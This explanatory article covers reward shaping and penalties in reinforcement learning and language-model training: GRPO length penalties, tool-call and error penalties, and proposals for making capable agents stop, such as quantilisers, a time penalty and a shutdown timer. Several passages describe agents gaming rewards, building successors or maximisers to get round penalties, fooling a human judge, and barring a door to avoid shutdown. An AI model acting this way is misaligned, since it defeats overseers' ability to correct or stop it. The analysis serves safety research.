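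MountainCarContinuous is a standard test task in which a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), the agent chooses a force *a* between −1 and 1, is penalized *a*² at every step, and receives a reward of 100 at the flag.

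An agent that picks forces at random loses a third of a point per step on average. After 300 steps, it has lost as many points as the flag gives, probably without reaching it. *Optimal Actor-Critic Policy with Optimized Training Datasets* (2021) notes that the reward stays negative unless the car reaches the flag. Standing still scores 0, which is the best result the agent can have seen before it finds the flag, so training pushes the force towards zero.

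Once there, the agent is stuck. A slightly larger force incurs a slightly larger penalty and still doesn't get the car up the hill, so every small change to the policy lowers its return. Reaching the flag may give a much higher return, but the agent would have to change its behaviour a great deal to do so.

In the 2019 experiments, training always ended with the car either reaching the flag or sitting motionless at the bottom of the valley. With ordinary potential-based shaping, it reached the flag in 20% of trials, partly because the car sometimes has to drive away from the flag to gain speed, and a potential over states can discourage that. Potentials that also depend on the action did better. *Look-ahead advice*, which compares each state and action with the next pair, succeeded in 40% of trials. *Look-back advice*, which compares them with the previous pair, succeeded in every trial.

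Müller and Kudenko used another version of the task, with a penalty of 1 for every step until the car reaches the flag, even when the engine is off. With the car's speed as the potential, their agents learned the task reliably when b was 0 or 1, and did best at 1. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 cancels the penalty on ordinary steps and adds 100 to the last one. This is the ending bonus from the section on small penalties. The car has no quick way to quit, because only reaching the flag ends the run early.

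### Learning to quit or to survive

An imitation learner can pick up the same habits from a reward that nobody wrote by hand. If D is the discriminator's probability that the expert made a move, the never-negative reward described earlier is −log(1 − D) and the never-positive one is log D. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists both among the standard choices. When the discriminator can't distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, D is 0.5, so −log(1 − D) gives 0.69 per step and log D gives −0.69.

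Kostrikov and colleagues used this to show how much a learner can achieve without imitating anyone. They fixed D at 0.5, so the reward was 0.69 at every step and contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop without falling, the agent still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and higher than the score of an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly.

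The never-negative reward failed when the task was to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded 600 human demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for a block, and an agent trained with this reward didn't learn to imitate them at all. It learned quickly once the discriminator also assigned a reward to the state after a run ends.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite bias in simulated drivers. Their reward is log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign but is usually negative. A run ends when a car crashes or leaves the road, so the drivers often learned to end it as fast as possible to avoid further negative rewards.

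An earlier version of the method added 5 to every reward. This made the incentive to survive depend on the discriminator, because a better discriminator gives lower rewards, which leaves the simulated drivers with less reason to avoid a crash. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the added amount after each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. For one existing model, this lowered the share of vehicles that collided from 1.38% to 0.70% on one set of traffic recordings and from 1.09% to 0.67% on another. On the first set, it also increased the cars' average distance from where the real drivers had gone, from 8.51 to 9.05 metres.

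Adding a constant at each step changes which policy has the highest return, because crashing ends the run. The paper says the constant encourages survival without changing the best behaviour as the discriminator sees it, but its own tests show the effect on the drivers. Higher targets made them more careful and, beyond a certain point, less realistic. The best target was 9 for one set of recordings and 33 for the other.

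Robot designers often add such a constant on purpose. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) rewards a two-legged robot for surviving. This is meant to discourage it from ending its runs early at the start of training, when it gets little reward for imitating the reference motion but is still penalized for its joint torques. *HuMBLE* (2026) does the same for a humanoid and says that the constant also keeps the total reward positive.

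A language model's run ends when it emits the marker that closes its answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) considers a model whose reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) is the logarithm of the probability that another model assigns to it. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and extra tokens cannot raise the total. Wherever the closing marker is at least as likely as any other continuation, the best policy is to stop at once. Subtracting the logarithm of a reference model's probability allows both positive and negative rewards and removes this built-in preference for short answers.

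The bias can also favour longer answers. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a reward learned from human demonstrations happened to increase with the length of an answer. When the researchers kept this reward fixed, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time. When they kept refitting the reward to the model's latest answers, the average stayed near 648. Refitting limits the growth because longer answers soon stop looking like the human ones, so the reward for length falls.

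### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against describing agents like the looping ones as chasing a bonus. In most deep reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. On this view, rewards and penalties shape an agent's dispositions, but the agent may or may not end up pursuing reward itself.

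Exploration is central to this argument because a reward cannot shape an agent that never receives it, however large the reward is. In the example of the car in the valley, the 100 points at the flag determine the best policy but have no effect on an agent that never gets there. That agent learned only from the penalty for using force.

Habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Jeon and colleagues' robots without hints ran with their legs turned inwards, most likely because that stance kept them from falling early in training. They still ran this way later, when it made them fall in fast turns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave bonuses only during training, but the agents trained on the bonus for getting closer still looped in tests, where looping earned nothing.

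That last result fits Turner's view but is weak evidence for it, because even an agent that was trying to collect the bonus could not have noticed that it was gone. The agents' networks no longer changed during the tests, had no memory and never received the reward as an input.

One reply to Turner is that some agents do calculate reward. AIXI, the ideal learner discussed earlier, chooses actions by adding up predicted rewards, and programs that plan with a learned model of reward do something similar. For these agents, a penalty is part of the goal as soon as the designer adds it. These cases limit the scope of Turner's argument but don't refute it, because it concerns agents that reward affects only through training.

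Another reply is that long and varied training might favour agents that pursue reward. A fixed habit earns reward only in situations like those that produced it, while an agent that works out what the training program rewards, and aims for that, can do well in new situations too. Turner's side answers that training can only strengthen computations that actually occur, so an agent that already earns reward by caring about something else, such as finishing its deliveries, may never begin to aim at the reward itself.

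The two views predict different behaviour when an agent learns that a penalty no longer applies. An agent that pursues reward should stop avoiding whatever was penalised, while one with a trained aversion should keep avoiding it, at least until further training changes the habit. Testing this requires an agent that can understand that the penalty no longer applies, which a network without memory on a small grid cannot do.

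## What happens when language models are charged for length, tools or errors?

Developers train many language models by trial and error on questions with checkable answers. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code on tests. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, and training makes the tokens of higher-scoring answers more likely. A right answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 2,000, so this reward doesn't discourage the model from writing thousands of tokens on an easy problem.

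Generating a token or calling a tool, such as a program that crops images, takes computing time and keeps the user waiting. Developers therefore penalize length or tool use in the reward, and some also penalize wrong answers. These penalties reflect real losses, but they can train a model to behave in ways that the losses don't justify.

### Two length penalties and what they reward

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared several length penalties on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model that they trained on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Write "correct" for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, ℓ for the number of reasoning tokens, and L for the maximum, here 8,192. Their flat penalty applies to every answer:

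reward = correct − 0.3 × ℓ/L

This penalty applies per step, and each token is a step. A thousand more tokens add a penalty of 0.037, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 3.7 percentage points. If the model cannot solve a question, the best policy is to give up at once.

The alternative is a bonus for short answers that only right answers can earn:

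reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L))

A wrong answer now earns 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. But the bonus can still favour a quick answer over a more accurate one. An immediate answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, which is higher than that of an answer with a 90% chance of being right that uses all 8,192 tokens.

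The results below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Training ran for 1,200 steps unless the table gives another number.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only, 1,000 steps | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Flat penalty, 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Flat penalty | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for right answers, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
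| Bonus for right answers, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Bonus that adapts to accuracy | 88.4% | 2,134 |

With the flat penalty, the model's answers first became more concise with little loss of accuracy, then shrank sharply and became too short to solve many of the problems. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with 30 problems, the model's accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

The collapse looks like a fault in the training rather than a sign that the penalty was so large that short answers had become the best policy. Under the flat penalty, the model's average reward on these problems was about 0.68 before training, 0.868 − 0.3 × 3,279/8,192 = 0.75 after 400 steps, and 0.66 after 1,200. The model therefore seems to have ended up worse by the measure it was trained on, even with the penalty included. The calculation is rough, because the test problems differ from the training problems and the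 token counts include the final answer as well as the reasoning.

Lee and colleagues attribute collapse to length penalties on wrong answers. All eight methods that applied a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that didn't. When they kept the bonus for right answers and varied the weight on wrong ones, even a weight of 0.01 ended in collapse. But that second comparison is hard to interpret. The formula they print for it penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what their analysis assumes. One of the two runs with no weight on wrong answers also collapsed, so the bonus for right answers can evidently cause collapse by itself.

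The adaptive method gives a bonus only for right answers. It compares each answer's length with the average length of recent right answers, raises the bonus gradually while accuracy holds, and cuts it faster when accuracy falls by more than two percentage points. This avoided the collapse, although accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results all come from one small model and very few runs per method.

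Answers can also shrink without any length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with an ordinary reward for right answers gradually reduced its reasoning to almost none. The paper's method adds a reward for substantive reasoning steps and a length penalty. When the researchers removed only the penalty, the answers grew until training became unstable. A length penalty can therefore also counteract a reward term that encourages padding.

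### How a tiny penalty acts at full strength

Much of this training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO, described in the previous section, needs a critic to estimate how well the agent should do. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

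The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model gives two right answers, and a small length penalty leaves them with rewards of 0.999 and 0.998. The average is 0.9985 and the spread is 0.0005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A right answer and a wrong one, with rewards of 1 and 0, would get the same advantages, so being slightly shorter counts for as much in the first pair as being right does in the second. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the spread in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

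Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, worked this out for groups of any size in which every answer is right. If the reward is 1 − λℓ, where λ is the penalty coefficient, then

advantage = −λ(ℓ − average ℓ) / (λ × spread of ℓ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Without it, λ would cancel completely. The cancellation fails only when the penalty is so small that ε dominates. With ε at 0.0001, the two answers above get about ±0.83. If the penalty were a hundred times smaller, they would get about ±0.05.

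If one answer is wrong and the rewards are 0.999, 0.998 and 0, the advantages are about 0.708, 0.706 and −1.414. The gap between the two right answers shrinks from 2 to 0.002, because the spread of rewards now comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong answers. The same λ therefore dominates the advantages on questions the model always gets right and barely affects them on questions it sometimes gets wrong.

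With a larger penalty, training can also discourage right answers in groups that contain both right and wrong ones. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three of each. Without a length penalty, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If the penalty lowers the rewards of the right answers to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, the average over all six answers is 0.255. The longest right answer, with a reward of 0.2, is below that average, so its advantage is −0.17.

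If wrong answers earn 0, a group's average reward is the average reward of its right answers multiplied by the share of answers that are right. A right answer that earns less than this group average gets a negative advantage, so training discourages it. When half the group is right, this happens only if the answer earns less than half the average for right answers. When 15 of 16 are right, the case that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers, it happens if the answer earns more than a sixteenth below that average. As the model gets better at a question, a smaller penalty is therefore enough to make training discourage a right answer.

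*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a different distortion, which occurs on questions the model rarely gets right when the length penalty applies only to right answers. Suppose two of eight answers are right and each has 1,000 tokens. Because they are equally long, comparing them should give no reason to shorten either. But GRPO averages over the whole group, and the six wrong answers count as having no length penalty, so it in effect compares each right answer's 1,000 tokens with an average of 250. The penalty then reduces the credit both answers get for being right.

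If every answer in a group is wrong, a flat penalty leaves length as the only difference between them, so training favours the shortest wrong answer. Lee and colleagues think that such groups, together with steady pressure from mixed groups, explain the collapse. The advantage stays bounded as the lengths in a group converge, contrary to their claim that it grows without limit. Its size is always 1 in a group of two and can never exceed √15, or about 3.9, in a group of 16, the size they used. A trivial difference in length still gets as much weight as a real difference in quality.

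### Training methods that avoid the division

Several variants of GRPO change this step:

- *Dr. GRPO* drops the division by the spread, so a penalty a thousand times smaller has an effect a thousand times smaller. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the price is higher variance in the training updates.
- *DAPO* skips groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. The spread in the groups that remain comes mainly from correctness, so λ keeps its meaning.
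- A developer can also divide by the spread over the whole batch of questions, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers for a system that recommends items.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long and −0.001 if it is 1,000. In one set of runs in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small model trained with this averaging tended to give longer wrong answers than right ones. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

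The arithmetic of dividing by the spread is clearer than its practical effect. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight answers, the division is nearly harmless, because the spread is between 0.33 and 0.5 in every group that contains both right and wrong answers. Problems arise with fractional rewards, such as those a length penalty produces. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, one model diverged when trained on fractional rewards, but another trained normally with some control on length, and the division even helped it.

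Chang and colleagues also found that λ still affected results under GRPO. A value of 0.0002 gave 4.0% higher accuracy than 0.0005 but shortened answers by 4.4% less. This is compatible with their derivation, since λ cancels only in groups where every answer is right. GRPO took 600 steps to make answers as short as DAPO made them in 50. They attribute this difference to DAPO's separate penalty for overlong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping groups.

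### Penalising only the part that adds nothing

A penalty on total length treats a necessary step of a proof like the third re-check of a finished sum. *APR* tries to separate the two. Chang and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning where the final answer first appears. In one small model's reasoning on MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one about 96% of the time, so the checking that followed rarely changed anything. They therefore penalise only the tokens after that point, and only if the answer is right:

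reward = correct × (1 − λ × tokens after the answer first appears)

They applied this to two models and compared the results with L1-Max, an earlier model whose developers penalised answers over a length limit.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, original | 85.1% | 3,112 | 19.2% | 7,278 |
| Smaller model, late tokens penalised | 84.7% | 1,513 | 29.0% | 3,767 |
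| L1-Max, same size | 84.8% | 1,899 | 28.8% | 2,893 |
| Larger model, original | 86.7% | 3,274 | 37.7% | 6,707 |
| Larger model, late tokens penalised | 90.3% | 1,494 | 44.0% | 3,051 |

The gains on AIME may partly reflect the tests' limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The smaller original model hit this limit before finishing its reasoning in 351 of 480 attempts, and a model that writes less can state its answer more often even if it reasons no better. L1-Max also started from a stronger model, which may make its method look better than it is.

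*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence against penalizing total length. Such a penalty shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.9%. A fixed penalty for every step badly hurt performance on AIME, where problems need long solutions. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps matched the 53.4% average accuracy of the paper's own method but produced longer answers.

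Shorter reasoning may also be harder to follow for people who read it to find out how a model reached an answer, but there is little direct evidence of this. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that proposes search queries. Under a fixed length penalty, the model went through a phase of giving its prediction with almost no visible reasoning, and further pressure then made the queries worse. According to the report, a short answer may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed something popular without using the input. Without the reasoning, a reader can't tell which. Lee and colleagues warn that shortening methods can reduce transparency, but they measured accuracy and length, not how well people understood the shortened reasoning.

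### How large must a penalty for errors be?

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model should always guess, because a guess might earn points. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests score language models this way, and that this encourages confident false statements. They propose telling the model how many points it will lose for a mistake and giving 0 for abstaining.

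The size of the penalty follows from the confidence that the designer wants to require. Let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one lose t/(1 − t), for some t between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays when p is above t, and abstaining pays when it is below.

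| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 |

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a penalty of 1/3 makes a blind guess worth exactly nothing.

The rule works only as well as the model's estimate of its chance of being right. If the estimate is 80% but the model is right 60% of the time, it will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose 0.6 on average. An error penalty also changes the value of further reasoning. At p = 0.7 and a penalty of 3, the best choice is to abstain for 0. If more reasoning would raise p to 0.85, answering would yield 0.4 on average, so the reasoning is worthwhile if its length penalty is below 0.4. Without an error penalty, the same reasoning would add only 0.15. A designer who penalises both errors and length therefore has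 to set the two penalties together.

Dividing by the group's spread interferes here as well. Suppose GRPO compares two responses, an attempt and an abstention. The attempt scores either 1 or −3, and the abstention scores 0. After division, the attempt gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, its average advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5, whether the penalty is 3 or 300. Pairs of two attempts or two abstentions don't change this, since their advantages add up to zero. In larger groups, right answers, wrong answers and abstentions occur together, so the size of the penalty matters again, and the threshold approaches t as the group grows. A designer who computes the penalty from t should check that the training method preserves that threshold.

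### Partial credit for slow programs

A program can give the right output and still be too slow to use. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model under each of six rewards, using programming problems with tests of increasing size. Under the loosest reward, a program earned 1 if it passed every test whose input was under 100 characters, which a slow program can do. Under the strictest, it had to pass all the tests. They then evaluated all six models on the full set of tests.

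On problems near the limit of the models' ability, fewer programs ran out of time or memory under stricter rewards, but more gave wrong output. The share of problems solved hardly changed. Each reward put the model at a different point on the same trade-off between speed and correctness.

Two sample problems illustrate this. In one, the task was to find where a set of falling bars comes to rest. The model trained on small tests tried a fast method, switched to a slow simulation when that failed, and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on all the tests kept revising the fast method and failed every time. On the other problem, which involved very large palindromes, the model trained on small tests submitted slow programs and failed all five attempts, while the model trained on all the tests found a fast method and succeeded once.

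Zheng and colleagues tried two shaped rewards that give partial credit, and neither improved on the existing trade-off between the two skills. The first gives a sixth of the reward for each size threshold that a program passes, which equals the average of the six separate rewards. The second is continuous and bases credit on the size of the smallest test that the program fails. For example, a program that first fails at 10,000 characters gets 0.5. The continuous reward did slightly worse.

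This partial credit isn't potential-based because it isn't subtracted at the end, so it can change which program is best to submit. Suppose a slow program is certain to pass every test of up to 10,000 characters and fail every longer one. A fast program has a 40% chance of passing every test and otherwise fails even the smallest. If only full success counts, the fast program has an expected reward of 0.4 and the slow program gets 0. With partial credit, the slow program gets 3/6 = 0.5 and becomes the better choice.

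Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the result to the shaped reward, which recombines the same test results without showing why a program failed. They support this with a simplified model of training, in which the best policy under the averaged reward is a kind of average of the best policies under the six separate rewards. They don't claim that this model describes the training they ran. That training used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's spread, so such division cannot be the cause.

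They then gave the model its failed program with a summary of how it had failed, and trained it on new attempts. This raised the larger model's solve rate on the full benchmark, when it reasoned without tools, to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for the same number of extra attempts without that information. The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent, and the paper treats them as exploratory.

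### Fewer tool calls without a penalty on them

A flat penalty for each tool call works like the cost of opening one of Weitzman's boxes, so a call is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than the penalty. Under GRPO, the penalty has its full effect when every answer in the group is right, which discourages unnecessary calls on easy questions. It also has its full effect when every answer is wrong, so the model learns to stop using tools on the hard questions where it may need them most.

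In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid such a penalty. Their model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. The training program makes the model give a quick answer just before the first tool call, and another after it has used the tool and reasoned about the result. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. The value of the tool call is the later score minus the earlier one, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one is worth 2, and a call that leaves the score unchanged is worth 0.

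A second rule determines which tokens get credit or blame for the final answer. The call gets no credit for a right answer if the model was already right before the call. It gets no blame if the model was wrong both before and after, so training doesn't discourage reasonable attempts on hard questions.

The resulting model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of its kind. On a test of finding small details in large pictures, it took 2.3 seconds per question, while the earlier model took 3.6. During training, the average response shrank from about 720 tokens to 640. Feng and colleagues interpret the shorter responses and delays as signs that the model calls its tool less often when it doesn't need it.

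They also tested a version that added the two scores instead of subtracting one from the other. Its reward rose fastest early in training because the model learned to write an answer into its reasoning before the call and get credit for it twice, but this version ended below ordinary GRPO. Subtraction gives no credit for an answer already written by then.

If a state's potential is the score of the model's quick answer there, the value of a tool call is an undiscounted difference in potential. Feng and colleagues cite the theorem on potential-based shaping to support their reward, but call this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". This is partly because they apply the shaping term to whole responses and divide it by the group's spread, and partly because a quick answer only approximates the value of a state.

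The terms also don't cancel over a whole run as the theorem requires, because the earlier score depends on what the model wrote before the call and nothing deducts the later score at the end. A model that is right from the start gets 0 for its tool call, while one that is wrong first and right afterwards gets 2, so the term slightly favours leaving the solution until after the call. The method also switches the term off when the call makes the answer worse, which makes it one-sided like the bicycle's bonus. The reward for the final answer limits these problems, since it still penalises a misleading call and has a weight of 1, compared with 0.15 for the tool term.

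## Could a time penalty or a deadline make a powerful optimiser stop?

Developers penalise language models for length and tool calls mainly to save computing time. A few researchers have proposed similar penalties to make a very capable agent stop working before it does harm.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if a parcel reaches its address and 0 otherwise. After delivering the parcel, it is 99% sure that the address was right. It could then switch itself off, but checking the label again would make it 99.9% sure, and watching the doorstep overnight or buying extra computers to look for errors in its own reasoning would add a little more. If such steps carry no penalty, each one has a positive expected gain, and the agent never reaches full certainty. It is like the searcher with free draws, who turned down every offer because a better one might come.

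This wastes electricity if the agent can only look up addresses, but an agent that can hire people, copy itself and acquire money might do great damage to gain the last thousandth of a percentage point of probability. Capping the utility at 1 doesn't help, because the agent is pursuing these small gains in probability.

### Settling for good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold, such as a 99% chance of success. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose, so it may be less safe than it sounds. Double-checking the label may give a 99.2% chance of success, and seizing control of the postal service 99.99%. Both plans pass, so the agent may adopt whichever it happens to consider first.

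Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that nothing in a satisficer's goal stops it from turning itself into a maximiser, and that it may have a reason to do so. If the best plan it can find by itself has a 97% chance of success and its threshold is higher, building a maximiser to do the job may be the only plan that meets the threshold.

Asking for an exact amount instead of a minimum leaves a similar loophole. An agent that must deliver exactly five parcels on average can toss a coin and deliver none or ten.

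These are attempts at *mild optimisation*, which LessWrong (2020) describes as pursuing a goal more mildly to limit Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Jessica Taylor and co-authors, 2016) includes mild optimisation among its research problems. Taylor suggested the *quantiliser*, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions that an ordinary operator might take. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it was for the operator, so a disaster that the operator had a one-in-a-million chance of causing has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. This limits how extreme each choice is, but it doesn't determine when the agent stops acting.

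### Penalising thought

A penalty on thinking could make an agent stop optimising. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers agents that are part of the world they act on, as any real machine is. Such an agent's utility function can refer to its own computation as well as to parcels. If thinking is penalised, the agent should stop looking for a better plan once the expected improvement is smaller than the penalty for the thinking needed to find it.

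It is hard to define thinking so that the agent can't avoid the penalty. *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019) gives two examples. If the penalty counts arithmetic operations, the agent might move its thinking to a device whose workings don't technically count as computation. If the penalty counts energy, the agent might invent a reversible computer, which could in principle use almost none. Both texts say the penalty still offers some protection, because the agent incurs it in full while devising and building such a workaround.

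How well this defence works depends on how much the agent can gain. If its utility lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept a loss of more than 1 to get round the penalty, so it won't develop a trick if doing so means a loss of 5. It could still use a trick that means a loss of only 0.01, perhaps because it has read about it. If the utility has no upper limit, a large enough gain will justify any trick.

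### Linsefors's time penalty

The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed penalising time instead. The agent chooses a finishing time T along with its plan and maximises

U(T) − λT

U(T) scores the state of the world at time T and must have a lower and an upper limit. T is measured from when the agent starts to optimise, so it includes time spent planning as well as acting. The designer sets λ.

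The limits on U guarantee an end. Running until T is worth at most Umax − λT, while stopping immediately is worth at least Umin. The agent therefore never plans to run beyond

T = (Umax − Umin)/λ

In practice it should stop much earlier, because most tasks give diminishing returns. Suppose U = 1 − e^(−T/10), with T in hours. This rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The agent stops when another hour adds less to U than it costs, which happens when

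(1/10)e^(−T/10) = λ

When λ is 0.01, e^(−T/10) is 0.1, so T is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 hours. The guaranteed limit in this case is 100 hours.

| λ per hour | Stops after | U when it stops | U minus the penalty | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.1 hours | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01 | 23.0 hours | 0.90 | 0.67 | 100 hours |
| 0.05 | 6.9 hours | 0.50 | 0.15 | 20 hours |
| 0.1 | at once | 0 | 0 | 10 hours |

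A fixed time limit would be simpler, but the designer would have to know in advance when further work stops being worthwhile. Linsefors lets the agent work that out. She prefers time to a penalty on the agent's effects on the world because time is a single quantity that doesn't depend on anyone's values. She also prefers physical time to a count of operations, since an agent that hands its work to another machine still has to wait for the result. (Physical time depends on the observer in general relativity, but a designer can get round this by choosing a reference frame centred on the machine.)

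Choosing λ is difficult. At 0.1 the agent never starts, and reducing λ tenfold adds 23 hours of work. The right value also depends on how fast the agent is. If progress follows 1 − e^(−T/τ), where a smaller τ means a faster agent, the agent stops when U reaches 1 − λτ. With λ at 0.01, an agent with τ = 10 stops at U = 0.9. An agent a hundred times faster stops after about 41 minutes, but at U = 0.999. The same λ therefore makes the more capable agent finish sooner but lets it optimise harder.

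The penalty also doesn't restrain the search over plans, since the agent still looks for the best combination of plan and finishing time. If a drastic plan reaches 0.95 in one hour and a careful plan takes five hours to do the same, the agent prefers the drastic one because it is quicker. If thinking takes time, the penalty gives the agent a reason to search less, but it isn't clear how much an agent could control its own search.

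The agent might also build a successor and switch itself off. Whether this benefits the agent depends on how the designer defines U. If U depends only on the world at time T, the agent gains nothing from what the successor does later. But many natural goals, such as keeping a forest healthy, concern the future. If the agent counts the expected future as part of the state at T, it can create a powerful successor in the first hour, stop, and avoid the rest of the penalty. One proposed fix is to reward only what the agent has achieved by T.

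Linsefors herself raised a further problem with an agent that is still running after T. Its actions can no longer affect U(T), so they matter only if T hasn't arrived. An agent that is 99.9% sure that T has passed will therefore choose its actions for the 0.1% chance that its clock is wrong. As evidence that T has passed accumulates, the agent acts on stranger and stranger assumptions.

Her remedy is to add a reward for being off:

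U(T) − λT + P(the agent is off at time T)

She could not find an objective definition of "off", so she relied on human judgement. The agent counts as off at time T if a person from the start of the run, shown the world at that time, would agree that the agent and all its helpers and successors are off. She would also ask that person whether the world is no worse than before. This brings back the human values that the time penalty was meant to make unnecessary, and gives the agent a reason to fool the imagined judge. A time penalty may favour honesty, but only where deception takes longer.

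### A deadline with a large penalty

In 2022 David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed a shutdown timer. The agent works on a task for a fixed time, can see a clock, and incurs a very large penalty if it is still running at the deadline. Events after the deadline do not affect its utility.

Let R be the largest total task reward the agent could earn before the deadline, with no task reward below zero. Let the penalty for missing the deadline be kR, and let q be the probability that the best policy misses it. The expected return of that policy is at most

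R − q × kR

Suppose the agent also has some way of shutting down on time with certainty. That earns at least 0, even if the agent does no work at all. The best policy must do at least as well, so R − qkR ≥ 0, which gives

q ≤ 1/k

With k at 100, the best policy may still risk missing the deadline, but in at most 1% of runs. If folding the laundry earns the full reward R but leaves the robot stuck behind a jammed door in 0.5% of runs, the job is worth R − 0.005 × 100R = 0.5R, so the robot does it. With k at 1,000, the same job is worth −4R, so the robot shuts down without folding anything. If the robot can also earn R in a way that is certain to end on time, it takes no risk.

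A deadline reduces the incentive to seize power. For an agent that cares about an unlimited future, even a tiny chance of being switched off early can mean an expected loss greater than the present task is worth. A laundry robot with ten minutes to live has much less to protect. If taking over the world takes at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin. It may still defend itself on a smaller scale. Suppose it could keep everyone away from its off switch by spending two minutes barring the door. That would use a fifth of its time, so it could be worthwhile if the robot expects a more than 20% chance of an early shutdown. The timer doesn't make the robot accept orders to stop before the deadline, and Dalrymple agrees that it is barely a form of corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

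Critics objected to the assumption that shutdown can be certain. If the best available method fails with probability p, the same argument gives only q ≤ p + 1/k, and the agent has a reason to reduce p. Reducing p by one in a million is worth k/1,000,000 times R. When k is 100, that is a ten-thousandth of R, but when k is ten million, it is 10R, more than the whole job is worth. An agent with such a large penalty might build a guardian to make sure it shuts down, and the guardian would have to keep running after the agent stopped.

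Dalrymple replied that with a moderate k the gain would be too small to justify building a successor. His critics answered that this assumes the agent has something better to do. Once it has folded the laundry with time left over, even a tiny increase in the probability of shutdown is the best thing it can still achieve.

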